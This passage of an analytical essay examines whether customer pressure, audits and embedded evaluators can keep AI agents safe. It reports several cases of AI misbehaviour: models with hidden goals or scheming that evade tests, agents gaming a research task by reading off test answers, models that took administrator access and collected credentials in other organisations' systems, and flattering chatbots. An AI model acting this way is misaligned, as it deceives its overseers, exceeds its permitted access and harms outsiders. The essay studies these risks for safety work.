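A similar system for AI agents wouldn't be hard to design. Sellers could pay into a pool run by a cloud marketplace or an insurers' association, which would assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat one test in five. This would address most of Zeltser's concerns. But the Gujarat experiment worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and get the right answer. If the first auditor misses a model's hidden goal, the second may miss it too, and both would get a bonus for agreeing.

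### Outsiders inside the developers

The developer holds most of the evidence about a model's goals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, had often tested only finished models itself. The paper points out that a model can do harm inside the developer long before release, that safety depends partly on the developer's monitoring, and that models may recognize tests. It adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development.

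In the autumn of 2026, developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organizations:

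| Evaluator | Known terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for attempts to subvert alignment or control |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | Work within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Work within an agreed scope |

They publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement also includes rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes.

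Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the questions closest to what a buyer would like to know. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its own alignment or the controls on it, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to assess how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

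OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable to buyers because a report of no problems means little if the evaluator couldn't see the relevant records.

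These evaluators have better incentives than an auditor who competes for sellers' business, but they aren't fully independent. METR, a nonprofit, secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably risk annoying a developer. But it still depends on developers for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, but decided which confidential facts METR could disclose.

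There is little sign so far that business customers use such findings. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, so few results are available. METR's report assesses whole companies, focusing on how they use and monitor AI internally, so a finance director would struggle to use it to judge one invoice agent. Changing AIUC-1's rule on vetting developers would be a simple way to bring these findings to buyers. The rule could require an agent's seller to obtain the evaluator's latest report on the underlying model and tell buyers what the evaluator found. The wholesaler would then learn of a problem even if it had never heard of METR.

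### What an alignment certificate would have to measure

"Aligned" is too broad a property to certify. An inspector would need to test for something narrower, such as whether a particular version of a model has a goal that it hides from its developer. The inspector would also need to know how often the test misses such a goal and how often it wrongly reports one. Those two error rates determine how much a certificate should change a buyer's estimate of the risk, but there are still no models known to have developed a hidden goal in ordinary training on which to measure them.

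Researchers can test audits by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden goal. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is about all a business customer can do.

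This is encouraging evidence that inspectors with enough access can find things that buyers can't. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also investigated only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would report a hidden goal in a model that had none.

Planted goals could also help keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever pays for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This was unnecessary in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the pollution again, but it may be the best available substitute for repeat measurements in AI. A certification body could secretly include models with planted goals among those it sends for audit, and pay auditors according to how many they caught. An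 auditor would have to catch 60 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of them.

The certificate would also have to account for developers training their models to pass. A developer that penalized suspicious reasoning, as Google did by accident, could get a clean result from an inspector who mainly read the reasoning. An embedded evaluator can check the training records for such penalties. It is therefore realistic now to certify facts such as who searched for hidden goals, what they could see and whether the developer had trained against the same evidence, but it is still far from possible to certify that a model has no hidden goal.

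Certificates would be much more useful to buyers if auditors published their error rates. Suppose an audit team finds 45 of 60 hidden goals planted as a test and wrongly flags three of 60 sound models. If real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones, the team's certificate would cut the wholesaler's chance of buying a scheming model from 14% to about 4%. If the team catches real ones half as often, the chance would fall only to about 10%.

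## Does customer pressure reach the most dangerous uses of AI?

Suppose auditors could always tell the wholesaler whether an agent had a hidden goal. The wholesaler and every other business would refuse any agent likely to steal from them. But a business has much less reason to refuse an agent that endangers other people, and it has no say in how a developer uses a model before selling it. Many of the people and organizations that use AI also aren't businesses.

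### A trillion-dollar disaster for $2,000

Suppose a firm's agent has a one in a million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for example by spreading through the computers that run a continent's power grids. The expected cost is $1 million a year. If the firm has $2 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50,000 would prevent expected harm worth 20 times its price. The firm would still turn it down, even if it knew the probability exactly, because other people would bear 99.8% of the cost of a disaster.

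Adding customers doesn't help. If 5,000 firms of this size use the same model and each runs the same risk, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but together they would pay at most $10 million to avoid it. A developer that could fix the model for $100 million would lose money by doing so.

The developer may have more to lose than its customers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It could lose all of that if courts made it pay for one firm's disaster, so it would count at least $131,000 of the $1 million in expected harm. That is about 65 times what the customer counts, but only 13% of the total.

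Dario Amodei thinks that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this view and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason is that a court can't collect more than a company has. Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophe.

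A disaster this large would probably hurt the firm's owners and staff too, and most of them wouldn't want to cause it anyway. But they have little selfish reason to spend money on preventing it. Even if the disaster were certain to kill them, a one-in-a-million chance of it each year would add less than a hundredth of the average American's yearly risk of dying on the road.

### When profit is enough to make companies careful

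In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked how much reason AI companies have to develop their systems responsibly, which includes testing a system properly and being willing to delay or abandon it. They mostly assumed that companies care only about profit. They didn't believe this, but treated it as a worst case.

They described three sources of pressure that make companies in other industries careful:

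| Source of pressure | When it works | Why it may fall short for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market forces | Companies and customers both know how safe a product is, and customers prefer safer ones | Neither can measure safety well, and much of the harm falls on outsiders |
| Liability | Courts can hold a company responsible, and it can pay | The harm may have many causes, or cost more than the company and its insurers can cover |
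| Regulation | Regulators understand the product and can keep up with it | AI is hard to understand and changes fast, and companies can move abroad |

If customers could check AI perfectly, that would solve the information problem in the first row, but outsiders could still be harmed. For example, some courts buy software that helps them decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who had no part in choosing it.

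Racing to be first makes the problem worse, because if one developer speeds up by testing less, its rivals fall behind unless they test less too. They may all end up in the same relative positions, but with more dangerous products. This argument assumes that being first is worth a lot, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader.

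Drug companies also want to get to market first, but they don't usually neglect safety to do so. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and market forces together make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Customer pressure could therefore help as part of such a system, even if it is too weak on its own.

Customer pressure would matter least if one developer suddenly got years ahead of the others. A system that could seize resources or undermine competitors would be valuable to its developer even if nobody wanted to buy it.

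### Seller, buyer and inspector

Developers can use their own models before any customer buys them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, which employees could use before outsiders. The median respondent estimated that it roughly quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

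The company's models increasingly do its research, including its safety research. In its October prospectus, quoted by Nolan, the company warns that misaligned behavior could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". A scheming agent in the wholesaler's accounts department can reach one firm's money, but one that works on AI research might reach the next model's training data, or the systems meant to contain it, before any customer had a chance to refuse it.

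In-house use can also harm outsiders directly. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had got into other organizations' real systems during security tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. But the systems' owners had no opportunity to turn the models down.

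When the wholesaler buys an agent, the seller wants the sale, the finance director wants safe payments, and either can say no. When a developer's own researchers want a model's help, their employer both trained the model and decides whether it is safe enough to use. Anthropic has loosened its policy on such decisions. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. Fortune (2026) concludes that the new policy leaves the company significantly less constrained by its own rules.

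The commercial reward for in-house use is large. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company may already have made much progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup coming from AI itself.

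Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

Checking this work is getting harder. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company cautions that this overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers have to read the extra code whether or not it is useful. If reading a colleague's changes once took an hour a day, it would now take eight. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. This helps with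 bugs, but a reviewer based on a similar model might share the faults it is supposed to catch.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would limit developers' in-house use of AI. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

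Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that the company won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He calculates that if people were six model generations away from losing control of AI, waiting 14 days for each would delay that by only 84 days.

Other estimates also put the delay at only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only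 slightly worse. Both estimates use forecasting models from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent.

The wait could also give customers time to find a new model's faults before it helps to build its successor, a benefit these estimates leave out. Amodei's wording restricts only research that would make later models more capable, so a developer could sell the new model in the meantime. If one in 1,000 of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers reported a particular fault each month, the company would receive about 24 reports in 60 days. A hidden goal would probably produce no reports, and the wholesaler's own cautious trial would barely have started.

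Customers have little reason to demand such a wait, since it doesn't help with their invoices. Amodei does think "market-like forces" can spread good practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. So the pressure he describes comes mainly from employees, who can see more of what happens inside a developer than customers can.

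### Armies, flattery and free downloads

Armed forces have strong reasons to want AI that follows orders, but they may be unable to wait for it. When the wholesaler had rivals, it accepted a success rate as low as (L − C)/(V + L), where V was the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure and C the cost of holding out. For a country that fears losing a war, C could be greater than L, and by the same formula the country would then accept any success rate. Secrecy also keeps armies from learning of each other's failures, and exercises can't fully reproduce combat. If an autonomous weapon escalated a conflict by accident, many of the victims would have had no say in buying it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, which limits how much reassurance it can offer.

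Consumers sometimes like a chatbot's faults, such as flattery. Someone who asks about their business idea may prefer the chatbot that praises it, and may have no accounts or audits to check the praise against. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users had seemed to like the update in small-scale tests, and OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Consumer pressure worked in this case, because public complaints helped to get the update withdrawn. It might not work against milder flattery that people enjoy without noticing.

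Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A developer loses money if many customers dislike a product, but a single user with bad intentions may be enough to cause a disaster. If only one in a million people who download a model would use it in an attack, that person can still train away its safeguards, and the developer can't cancel their access.

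Theft creates the same problem for models that developers meant to keep private. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights.

Open weights do make models easier to inspect. When Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model, the teams that found it could study the model's internals, although they also had its training data, which developers often don't publish. A university could search an open model for hidden goals and publish the results, and the wholesaler could then avoid that model. But people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

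### How much business customers still help

There are several reasons to think ordinary commercial use makes these other uses safer. One is that a developer's own staff suffer when a model is unreliable. Anthropic's employees have had to correct Claude less often as it has improved, and its success rate on their most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. Some can also examine training records, which the wholesaler never sees. So in-house use probably eliminates clumsy misbehavior faster than selling the model does.

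But Anthropic measures success by having another Claude model judge whether the work got done without corrections. A model that did excellent work while quietly weakening a safety study would score well. Research is also harder to judge than invoices. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and some of the agents gamed the task. One ignored the weak supervisor and picked the most common answer, and another ran code against tests to read off the right answers. Anthropic caught these cases, but someone who saw only the scores might have missed them.

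Developers usually sell the same models they use in-house, so fixing a fault for customers often fixes it for the developer too. This should work well for models that game tests or falsely report that work is finished. But a model may have helped to build its successor before any customer complains. In-house work also differs from customers' work. An agent that pays invoices honestly has had no chance to tamper with another model's training, and good behavior in one setting doesn't always carry over to another.

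Business customers' money gives them real influence over developers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $68 billion a year, so if a scandal drove away customers who provided a third of that, the rest would barely cover the spending. Mills says that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of Anthropic's contracts require it to make minimum payments regardless of demand.

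A developer that needs sales will try hard both to avoid failures that frighten customers and to build a better model than its rivals. The revenue pays for safety research and for training stronger models. Anthropic admits that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Failures in ordinary business use might at least give some warning before something much worse happens. Suppose a type of fault causes 20 small, visible failures for every disaster, and that they occur independently and at random. The chance that the disaster comes first is one in 21, or about 5%. That would be fairly reassuring if developers and governments reacted to the first small failure. But customers might see no warning if a scheming model avoided small failures, or if the most dangerous model never left the developer's premises. Askell and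 colleagues also argue that waiting to see which systems fail is risky when a failure could be irreversible.

The clearest warnings of 2026, the break-ins at other organizations, came from developers' own tests and not from customers.
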